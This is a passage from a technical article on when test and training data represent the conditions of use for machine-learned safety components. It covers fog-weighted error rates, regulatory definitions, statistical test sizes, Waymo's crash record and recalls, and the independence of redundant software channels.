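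The developer can correct the estimate without collecting any new images. The test already supplies the error rate for each kind of weather, so the developer only needs the true share of fog to calculate 0.39%. Survey researchers make the same correction. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020) describes an American mental health survey in which men made up 47.5% of the sample but 49.1% of the population, so the researchers gave the men's answers slightly more weight.

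A developer who knows how often each condition occurs in operation can deliberately test on different proportions. If half the test frames are foggy, the raw error rate of 1.55% is useless as a forecast, but weighting the clear and foggy rates by 90% and 10% gives 0.39% again. This estimate is also more reliable than one from a test set of the same size with 2% fog, because the foggy rate comes from 25 times as many frames.

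A safety argument may need more than the 0.39% average, because anyone who crosses the road on a foggy morning faces the 3% rate, which is 30 times the rate in clear weather.

### Completeness, balance, labels and volume

People often confuse representativeness with other good properties of data. Each dataset in the following table has the named property but is not representative of a service in which 10% of frames are foggy.

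| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every relevant kind of case, at any frequency | 9,990 clear frames and 10 foggy ones |
| Balance | Equal numbers of each kind | 5,000 clear frames and 5,000 foggy ones |
| Accurate labels | A correct label on every frame | 10,000 clear frames, all correctly labelled |
| Volume | A large number of frames | 10 million clear frames |

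Completeness is the same as coverage. Weighting the data cannot make up for missing conditions, because a test set without fog gives no error rate for fog. A dataset drawn at random from real driving may also be incomplete. If wheelchair users appear in one frame in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 frames will probably contain none.

The word "balance" can cause misunderstandings between professions. In machine learning it usually means equal numbers, as in the table. Thomsen and Zhang use it as survey statisticians do, to mean that a sample's averages equal those of the population, which is close to matching the frequencies of use.

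Wrong labels can distort a test even if the images are perfectly representative. If the labels are wrong on another 0.1% of clear frames, a detector with a true error rate of 0.1% will appear to have a rate of about 0.2%. Mistakes that the labeller and the detector share are more dangerous. If both overlook a person who is faint in fog, the test counts the miss as a correct answer.

A large sample can still be biased. The best-known example is a 1936 poll by the magazine *Literary Digest*, which received 2.4 million replies and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would get 43% of the vote for US president. He got 62%. Zhao attributes the error to a selection that favoured wealthy people and to the many people who did not reply. More replies would have reduced the random error but not the bias, and *Bit by Bit* describes such estimates as "precisely inaccurate". Similarly, ten million test frames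 with 2% fog would give a very precise estimate of 0.158%, but the rate in service would still be 0.39%.

### Why training and testing need different data

Training reduces the average loss, so each kind of case influences the network roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. If people who have fallen in the road appear in one frame in 10,000, a network that misses all of them can still get 99.99% of frames right. Developers therefore add more images of rare hazards than real driving would supply, or give those images more weight in the loss. Training data need to cover the range of cases, with extra examples of the dangerous or difficult ones.

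Over-representing a rare case in the training data can make a network overestimate its probability in service. Suppose half the training images show a pedestrian, and the network gives a score of 0.5 to a blurred shape that is equally likely to appear with or without a pedestrian in view. If only one image in 100 shows a pedestrian in service, the true probability for that shape is 1%. A car that uses the score as a probability will brake for far too many blurred shapes, so the developer has to correct the scores or the braking threshold.

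Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured a similar trade-off using US census data. They trained linear models to predict the incomes of people in California from samples of 31,306 people. One sample matched the population's proportions of age, sex and race. Another favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics, to cover the range of people more evenly. The model trained on the proportional sample had the lower overall error, but the one trained on the more even sample did better on two measures of fairness between White people, who made up 62.2% of the data, and Native Americans, who made up 0.9%. A linear model has few parameters, so fitting one group better can easily make it worse for another. The trade-off may be smaller for a large neural network, which has more parameters with which to fit both groups.

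To estimate a failure rate, developers need test data in which scenes occur as often as they do in use, or known weights to correct for the difference. They have neither when they pick difficult scenes from recordings by hand, because nobody knows how likely each scene was to be chosen. These scenes are good for finding faults, but the error rate on them does not predict the failure rate in use. Developers who want to do both may therefore need two test sets.

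### Conditions that nobody listed

Matching frequencies and covering every case both require a list of the kinds of cases. Kiær hoped that a sample that matched the population on the features he could check would also match it on others. He compared the sample to a small barrel and the population to a large one. If samples taken from every part of both barrels had the same composition, he thought it fair to draw conclusions about the rest of the large barrel from the small one.

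Chasalow and Levy call a match on every feature at once the "universal representativeness ideal". They explain that it is impossible because nobody can check every feature and every combination of features. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) makes the same point by calling representativeness "dimension-specific". For example, SMIRK's test images could include the right share of children and still show no girls.

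Combinations of features are easy to overlook even when every feature is on the list. If half of all driving takes place at night and 10% in fog, a dataset can match both figures without including any driving on foggy nights. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use five features with two values each, which gives 32 combinations. Ten such features would give 1,024.

Random sampling helps here because it does not depend on a list of conditions. The statistician Margaret Hogg, quoted by Chasalow and Levy, argued that only a random sample justifies drawing conclusions about features that nobody can test from features that someone has tested. A random sample of real driving will contain unlisted conditions at roughly their true frequencies, but it will probably miss the rarest ones and cannot include driving that has not happened yet.

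Developers can also try to keep unfamiliar inputs away from the network. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires the surrounding system to pass on only inputs that fit the operational design domain and the function that the developers intended during training. The system therefore needs a reliable way to recognise inputs that do not fit. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report on safe.trAIn, a project on obstacle detection for a driverless regional train. They list such a method among the things needed to handle rare and difficult cases. The project could not show that it had solved this problem.

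### Conditions that change

Chasalow and Levy conclude that representativeness is specific to a time and place, so a dataset that was representative when an authority approved the system may not remain so.

The remedy depends on what has changed. If fog becomes more common but looks the same, the developer can recalculate the error rate from the old test results. If a new kind of vehicle appears, such as the electric scooter, the old results don't cover it and the developer needs new images. Changes within a familiar category are the hardest to notice. For example, pedestrians may start wearing clothes that the detector handles badly, while the number of pedestrians stays the same.

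A vehicle may also meet conditions that engineers did not design it for. The standard ISO 34503 calls the conditions it was designed for the operational design domain, and the real conditions it may meet the target operational domain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assess representativeness only where the two overlap. This is reasonable for judging a dataset, but it leaves out cases such as a car driving into fog it was not designed to handle, which a safety argument has to address separately.

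A system's own behaviour may also change the conditions it operates in. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always brake for them, more people may step into the road without looking. Data collected before the cars arrived would then understate how often this happens, however carefully the developer sampled them. If twice as many people step in front of the car, a detector that misses the same share of pedestrians as before will miss roughly twice as many.

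Collision avoidance for aircraft has the same problem, because each advisory changes where the aircraft are a few seconds later. If a network gives different advisories from the tables it replaces, they will also lead to different situations from those in the old records. Coverage is less affected by such changes than a frequency match is, since a dataset that contains people who step out without looking still contains them when they become more common. To learn the new frequencies, developers have to collect data after the system enters service, for example from a small first fleet.

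### Simulated data

A developer can give simulated data any proportions. If 10% of service is foggy, the simulator can produce exactly 10% fog, and it can add any number of fallen pedestrians without putting a person at risk. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note that people use synthetic data both to copy real frequencies and to fill gaps in coverage.

Simulated data can therefore satisfy both definitions that rely on counting cases and still give a wrong error rate. If the detector errs on 1% of simulated foggy frames and 3% of real ones, a test set with the correct share of simulated fog gives an overall error rate of 0.19% instead of 0.39%. Both datasets label these frames "foggy", but the images differ in some way that affects the network.

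Zeller and Schnitzer's experience suggests that the gap between synthetic and real data is harder to deal with than a shortage of some kinds of case. They considered existing methods adequate for insufficient representation in the train's data. They also found ways to measure the gap and a theoretical argument for handling it, but the project could not show that it had reduced the gap sufficiently, and they knew of no publication that had shown this.

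### How the rules word the demand

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, uses "representative" to mean matching frequencies. In the definition quoted by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, data are representative if their distribution "corresponds to the information in the environment of the phenomenon to be captured". The specification lists completeness, accuracy and the independence of datasets from one another as separate properties.

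The definition also requires the data to be "free of biases". "Data" here includes training data, so read literally, a developer who deliberately added images of fallen pedestrians would violate the definition. A sensible reading would require the strict match for data used to estimate a failure rate, but allow justified departures from that match in training data.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for data that covers the expected operating conditions and matches how often they occur. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA's guidance calls for an operational design domain for the learned component itself, more detailed than the one for the whole system. Developers use this domain to check that the dataset is complete and representative of the expected operating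 conditions. In Werner and colleagues' framework, the domain has to contain both the ranges and the distributions of the operating parameters. For a collision-avoidance network, a range would give the smallest and largest distances to another aircraft, which is enough to check coverage. A distribution would also give how often each distance occurs, which a developer needs to check that the frequencies match.

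Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which binds car and aircraft makers only indirectly, has the most flexible wording. Training, validation and testing data must be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. The article does not define "representative", but because it ties the data to a purpose and requires "appropriate statistical properties", it comes closest to the idea of data that are good enough for a stated use. It also allows datasets to meet the requirements in combination, so training data could include extra hazards while test data reflect their true frequencies.

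Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the boundaries between kinds of condition to standards for each field or, where there are none, to expert judgement. These boundaries can decide whether a test set counts as representative. Suppose the detector's 3% error rate in fog combines 1% in light fog and 11% in dense fog, and a fifth of the foggy test frames show dense fog. If half the fog in service is dense, the error rate in fog is 6%, and the overall rate with 10% fog is 0.69% instead of 0.39%. A developer who lists only "clear" and "foggy" could still report a perfect match if exactly 10% of the test set were foggy.

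## How representativeness can be shown, and how much data it takes

A developer can always split a condition further, such as fog into light and dense fog, so showing that data are representative requires a rule for when to stop splitting. Some methods check the data against a list of conditions, and others compare the data with recordings made in service. Neither gives a failure rate, so the developer also has to work out how many test cases are enough.

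### Covering combinations of conditions

Many developers start from an ontology of the operational design domain and turn it into a list of attributes, such as weather, light and clothing. Suppose there are ten attributes with four values each. The number of combinations is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

which is too many to stage or record. K-way coverage, a method from software testing, asks for less. With k = 2, every pair of values from two different attributes has to occur together in at least one scenario. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten attributes, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values:

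45 × 16 = 720

Each scenario sets all ten attributes, so it covers 45 pairs. The developer therefore needs at least 16 scenarios, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough. With k = 3 there are 7,680 triples, and covering them takes at least 64 scenarios.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. A dataset may contain fog at night, dark clothing at night and dark clothing in fog, but nobody in dark clothing on a foggy night. Pairwise coverage also requires only one example of each pair, and a detector that handles one foggy night may fail on the next. Increasing k, the number of conditions combined, does not help with attributes that nobody listed.

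Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, describe a more demanding use of such a list. Developers divide the operational design domain into many narrow "micro" domains. For each one, they check that the training data represent it properly and that the network performs well in it. An assessor can then trace each micro domain to its own requirement and tests. This approach also multiplies the test data needed, because each micro domain must have enough cases to produce its own result.

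### Comparing a dataset with recordings from service

A two-sample test checks whether a sample from the dataset and one from recorded operation could have come from the same source. It does not require a list of conditions.

One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. The developer chooses a formula for how similar two frames are, then calculates

MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

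If A and B have the same distribution, the result is close to zero. In the fog example, the test set has 2% fog and the service has 10%. If two frames count as similar (1) when they have the same weather and dissimilar (0) otherwise, then MMD² = 0.9608 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.884 = 0.0128. To check whether chance could explain this value, a program shuffles the frames between A and B many times and recalculates MMD² each time. If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the program reports a difference.

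A classifier two-sample test trains a second network to predict which of two samples a frame came from. If the network is right about half the time on new frames, the test has found no difference between the samples.

De Candido (2023), in *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, applied both tests to two public datasets of highway driving, highD and NGSIM. The classifier distinguished the two datasets with more than 90% accuracy, but its accuracy was about 50% when both samples came from the same dataset. The MMD test gave the same result in both cases. The difference between the datasets reduced the accuracy of lane-change prediction networks by up to 70%.

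These two datasets differed a lot. Smaller differences can be dangerous and still hard to detect. The best possible classifier is right with a probability of

½ + ½ × total variation distance

In the fog example the distance was 0.08, so if the samples differ only in their share of fog, no classifier can correctly identify which sample a frame came from more than 54% of the time. Distinguishing that accuracy from guessing takes several hundred frames, yet the error rate in service was two and a half times the rate in testing.

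Missing rare cases are much harder to detect with a two-sample test. Suppose wheelchair users appear in one service frame in 10,000 and never in the dataset. The best possible classifier can then tell service frames from dataset frames with 50.005% accuracy, and distinguishing that from 50% takes roughly 400 million frames. Someone who thought to look for wheelchair users would find the gap far sooner, because 30,000 random service frames have a 95% chance of including at least one. So passing a two-sample test cannot replace the list of conditions. Failing one can also be a false alarm, since a new camera may change every image slightly without affecting the detector. Before the system enters service, there may also be few recordings to compare with the dataset.

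Gokavarapu and colleagues go a step further and turn a measured difference into a limit on the error rate:

error in service ≤ error in the test + ρ × L

Here ρ is the average distance the inputs of one dataset would have to move to turn them into the other, and L limits how fast the error can change as an input changes. A solver can supply L. The error must be a graded score between 0 and 1, because a count of misses jumps from 0 to 1 and has no such limit.

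With ρ = 0.05 and L = 2, the formula adds 10 percentage points to the test result, which makes it useless for a detector with an error rate below 1%. L would have to be at most 0.02 for the formula to add no more than 0.1 points. The formula also requires the relation between images and correct answers to stay the same. If a faint upright shape in fog is usually a post in one region and usually a person in another, the formula no longer holds, and unlabelled recordings would not reveal the change.

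### Coverage inside the network, and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have also defined coverage using the outputs of a network's hidden layer. They run the test images through the network, record each unit's output and divide its range into intervals. Coverage is the share of intervals that at least one image reached. A layer of 100 units with ten intervals each has 1,000 intervals to cover. The method is attractive because an interval that no test image reaches may point to a kind of image that nobody thought to list.

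But the measure counts images as different only if the network responds to them differently. If the network responds to a person in dark clothing as it does to an empty road, images of such people add no coverage, and the measure can't reveal that the detector misses them. Unrealistic images can also fill intervals without making the tests more thorough. Thomas and Conrad report that there is no universally accepted way to measure the structural coverage of a learned component.

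The same internal outputs can help recognise unfamiliar inputs in service. De Candido groups the network's internal outputs into clusters and rejects a classification if the new input lies too far from the centre of its cluster. The developer sets the permitted distance, for example so that 95% of familiar inputs fall within it.

If the limit excludes 5% of familiar frames and the camera supplies ten frames per second, the system raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Excluding only 0.1% reduces this to one every 100 seconds but lets more unfamiliar inputs pass. Developers can easily measure the rate of false alarms, but they can measure how often unfamiliar inputs pass only with the examples they thought to collect.

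### How many trials without a failure

Now suppose that the test cases do match the conditions of use. Each is an independent trial in which the system fails with probability p. The probability of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A developer who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials to make a clean result unlikely if the rate were p or higher. "Unlikely" here means a probability of at most 5%:

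(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step uses ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| one in a million | about 3 million |
| one in a billion | about 3 billion |

A single failure raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

Some targets can be shown with a feasible amount of data. According to Thomas and Conrad, the safe.trAIn project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate for its driverless train. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as an obstacle on the track. About 300 independent obstacles would be enough to show this probability overall. Showing it for each of the 720 pairs of conditions would take at least 16 × 300 = 4,800 scenarios, and showing it for each of the million full combinations would take about 300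 million.

Showing that a system meets a target of 10⁻⁶ failures per demand takes 3 million demands without a failure. If 100 test cars each had one pedestrian per day step into its path, collecting that many demands would take 82 years.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the number of miles without a death that would show a self-driving car to be no worse is

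3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

The underlying result dates from 1993, when Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing life-critical software for long enough to establish its required failure rate is infeasible. Showing that software meets the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, for example, would take three billion hours of testing without a failure.

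Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what an assessor should believe after a clean test. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system runs for t hours without a failure, the probability that it survives another s hours is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is only one half. For a 95% chance, the failure-free test has to last 19 times as long as the period of use. An assessor can justify more confidence only with other evidence, such as the quality of the design process, but learned components mostly lack such evidence.

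Concentrating on difficult cases can shorten the test. If one demand in 1,000 is difficult and the system never fails on the others, an overall failure rate of 10⁻⁶ allows a rate of 10⁻³ on difficult demands, which takes about 3,000 trials to show. But the developer would have to know how often difficult demands occur and prove that the easy ones never cause a failure. Testing alone cannot prove the second point, for the reason just given.

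*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) separates the statistical precision of evidence from its completeness and validity. More trials of the same kind improve only the precision.

### Why frames from one video are not independent trials

The formula assumes independent trials, and frames from the same video are not independent. At ten frames per second, a ten-second video supplies 100 frames of the same person in the same coat against the same wall. If the detector misses that person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. Three million frames may therefore be too few to support a claim of one failure in a million.

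In the extreme case, the detector gets either every frame of a video right or every frame wrong. Three million frames from 30,000 videos then count as only 30,000 trials, which support a failure rate of 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. If the frames were independent, they would support a rate 100 times lower, one in a million.

Usually the frames of a video are only partly alike. Survey statisticians have a formula for such groups. With m frames per video and a correlation r between them, n frames are worth about

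n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With m = 100 and r = 0.5, three million frames are worth about 59,000. Different videos can be related too, if the same car recorded them on the same street in the same week. The developer therefore has to decide what to treat as one trial, and for braking a whole encounter with a pedestrian is more sensible than a frame.

Splitting the frames of one video between training and testing causes another error. The network has then already seen the person it is tested on, so the test result will probably be too good.

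### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction seems to offer a guarantee without so much data. It works with any trained model and turns a single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, for example 95%. For a pedestrian classifier it could go like this:

- Collect 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
- Give each image a strangeness score, 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label.
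- Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the limit.
- For a new image, output every label whose strangeness is within the limit. The answer may be "pedestrian", "no pedestrian", both or neither.

The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it lies beyond the 950th place is therefore at most 5%. This is true even for a bad network, though a bad network will often answer "both".

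The condition about the source is the assumption that the calibration images represent the conditions of use. Suppose that they contain 2% fog, and that the sets miss the right label for 4% of clear images and 54% of foggy ones. The average is 5%, as promised:

0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 54% = 5%

In a service with 10% fog it becomes

0.90 × 4% + 0.10 × 54% = 9%

Developers can calibrate separately for clear and foggy images to get a guarantee for each, but this works only for conditions they have listed and can recognise.

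Conformal prediction also needs a lot of data when failures must be rare. To guarantee an error rate of at most α without always including every label in its prediction set, it needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration images, which is 999,999 for an error rate of one in a million.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits the gap between a network's error rate on the data it has seen and its error rate on new data from the same source. The simplest version covers a choice among M possible networks. With n independent examples and a permitted risk δ that the bound is wrong,

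gap ≤ √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For one finished network and a separate test set, M = 1. With 10,000 test images and δ = 5%, the gap is at most 1.2 percentage points.

A useful bound is harder to get from the training data alone. Training picks a network because it does well on those data, so the bound has to allow for the chance that any network training could have picked does well on them by luck. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With a million training images, the formula limits the gap to 333 percentage points, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 100. For a network of the size used for ACAS Xu, with about 13,000 weights, 100 million examples would lower the limit to about 4 points.

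Newer bounds use better measures of a network's complexity, such as the size of its weights, but large networks remain difficult. All of these bounds require the new data to come from the same source as the old. Like conformal prediction, they extend a result from a sample to the population it represents, but provide no evidence that this population matches what the system will encounter on the road.

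### What EASA's research project found

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find out which of these methods would work for approving learned components in aviation. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. The results are in the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). The project used three cases:

- a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of 10% wrong words across accents that include French and Chinese
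- a system that finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy
- networks that replace the ACAS Xu tables

The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, and drew on more than 80 publications and tools. They tried the most promising methods on small datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on the aviation cases.

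The MLEAP Consortium found most of the methods useful, but none measured completeness or representativeness directly. An ideal method would isolate each factor, but none of those tested isolated even a subset, so experts had to interpret every result. The methods worked on tables of numbers and on images, but those for speech gave no helpful results. The consortium recommends using the operational design domain to specify the data in advance, and the trained model's errors to find what data is still missing.

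Generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, as the arithmetic above would suggest. The consortium warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with how well networks generalise, and that the bounds rest on assumptions about data quality. In the ACAS Xu case, two attempts to compensate for unbalanced data did not clearly improve generalisation.

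These findings come from one project, and better tools may have appeared since 2024. Still, its researchers had access to industrial data and tried many methods on real tasks. An applicant who claims that a dataset is representative will have to defend that claim as an expert judgement supported by the measurements.

### What driverless taxis show about common crashes

Data collected in service avoid part of the problem because they come from the actual conditions of use. The largest body of such data comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

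| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counted 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, against 93 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The figures for serious injuries imply about 3 crashes, against 58 expected. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. By the same reasoning as for failure-free trials, observing 3 crashes rules out, with 95% confidence, a crash rate that would produce more than about 8 on average over that distance.

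The choice of benchmark is more likely to make the comparison misleading. Waymo adjusts the human rates to the parts of each city where its cars drive, the same kind of weighting as for fog. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. It could not adjust for the time of day. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, applied the method to an earlier 56.7 million miles.

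An outside analysis found a smaller effect in the same direction. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers at IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, judged which crashes a person would have reported to the police, and found 68% fewer of them per mile than for human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars drove few miles, the rate was 4% higher. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage.

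The human drivers in both comparisons include people who are drunk, tired or distracted, and many of their cars are old. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that compared its cars with newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober and attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

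The evidence is therefore strong for common crashes on city streets in these places. It does not cover snow, which is rare in these cities, or freeways, which Waymo left out because it had driven too few miles on them. The evidence is also inconclusive for some rarer kinds of crash. For example, Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, but that difference is not statistically significant.

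Deaths are rarer still. The 271.3 million miles nearly reach Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but at the human fatality rate they used, only about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Waymo states that it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. The total also combines miles driven by many versions of the software, whereas Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes a constant failure rate.

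### Failures in rare conditions

Waymo's recalls show failures that a crash rate can leave out. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have been enough, because the car recognised the danger but responded wrongly. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain to exclude places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads.

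NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past freeway ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo attributed this to software that failed to recognise the zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. It updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving.

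The problem returned, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). From 11 November, California barred Waymo from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its cars and stopped freeway trips.

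The filings show that the finished system could not handle some conditions it met in service, and that a fix aimed at those conditions was not enough. They do not establish whether such scenes were missing from the training data. The incidents also came in clusters, because cars with the same software failed in the same way in similar places, so seven cars at roadworks on one day cannot be counted as seven independent trials.

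None of the autumn incidents caused a collision, so they would not appear in a comparison of crash rates even if it covered freeways. A fleet can have a serious fault despite an excellent crash record. Its operator can find the fault by recording near misses and broken traffic rules as well as crashes, but only after the cars have met the condition that exposes it on a public road.

New software can also introduce a fault that miles driven on earlier versions could not have revealed. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for school buses and then drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software wrongly treated the cars as blocking the bus and moved them out of its way. Waymo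 knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and installed a fix in November.

A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars over school bus safety (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). According to Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), the inquiry concerns whether that fix worked. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards. The crash record could hardly decide this in advance, because each release would need 275 million miles of its own without a death, which is more than the whole fleet had driven by June 2026.

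## Redundancy and the assumption that failures are independent

Redundancy seems to offer a way around the 3 million failure-free trials needed to show that a detector fails at most once in a million demands. Showing that it fails at most once in 1,000 takes only about 3,000 trials, and a car could carry two such detectors. Engineers call each of the parallel parts a channel. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian, it misses a person only when both channels fail:

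P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If channels A and B each fail once in 1,000 demands, the failure rate of the pair depends on how often they fail together. If the failures are independent, B is no more likely to fail when A fails than at any other time, and both fail once in a million demands. If B fails on a tenth of the demands on which A fails, both fail once in 10,000. If B fails whenever A does, both fail once in 1,000, so the second channel adds nothing. Each channel has the same failure rate in all three cases, so they cannot be distinguished by testing the channels separately.

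### Identical parts and common causes

Hardware redundancy means installing several parts of the same design. It works well against wear, because two pumps differ slightly and one usually breaks down before the other. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, independent failures from wear can make redundant hardware much more reliable, but the same conclusion does not follow immediately for software.

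A common-cause failure is the failure of several redundant parts, such as pumps, at once for a shared reason, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake. Engineers often allow for this with a beta factor, the probability that when one channel fails, the others fail too from a common cause. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites hardware data with beta factors between 0.07 and 0.4. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands would then fail together 70 to 400 times per million demands, instead of once if their failures were independent. The beta factor may rise as the channels improve, if developers remove the ordinary faults and leave the shared ones, but Littlewood found little hard evidence on this.

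Copies of a program offer less protection, because they all contain the same design mistakes. A second computer running the same pedestrian detector helps if the first breaks, but given the same image it will miss the same pedestrian. Copies can behave differently if their internal states differ. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software. They tolerated 82% of software failures, because many of these occurred only in particular machine states. A detector that judges each image separately keeps no such state, so its copies can give different results only if they receive different images.

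### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming is meant to avoid shared design mistakes. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, all the programs receive the same input, and a voter selects the output that most of them produce. The method works only to the extent that the programs fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of the programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. Each program had to determine from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all worked from the same written requirements and were told not to discuss the project. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a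 different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%.

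Based on their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, also failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. A system that needed only one of the two to be right would have been no more reliable than version 8 alone.

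Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons give the same result in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the task required. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer handled only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification.

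Averaged over all possible groups of three programs, majority voting still reduced the failure rate from about 700 per million inputs to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 1. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average improvement does not guarantee that a particular system will be more reliable than a single program.

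### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three former students criticized the experiment. They called the programming process casual and the 200 entry tests inadequate for life-critical software, and thought the task too small to allow much diversity. Avizienis argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. The critics also cited an experiment at Avizienis's university, the University of California, Los Angeles, in which identical faults were rare among six programs written in six languages.

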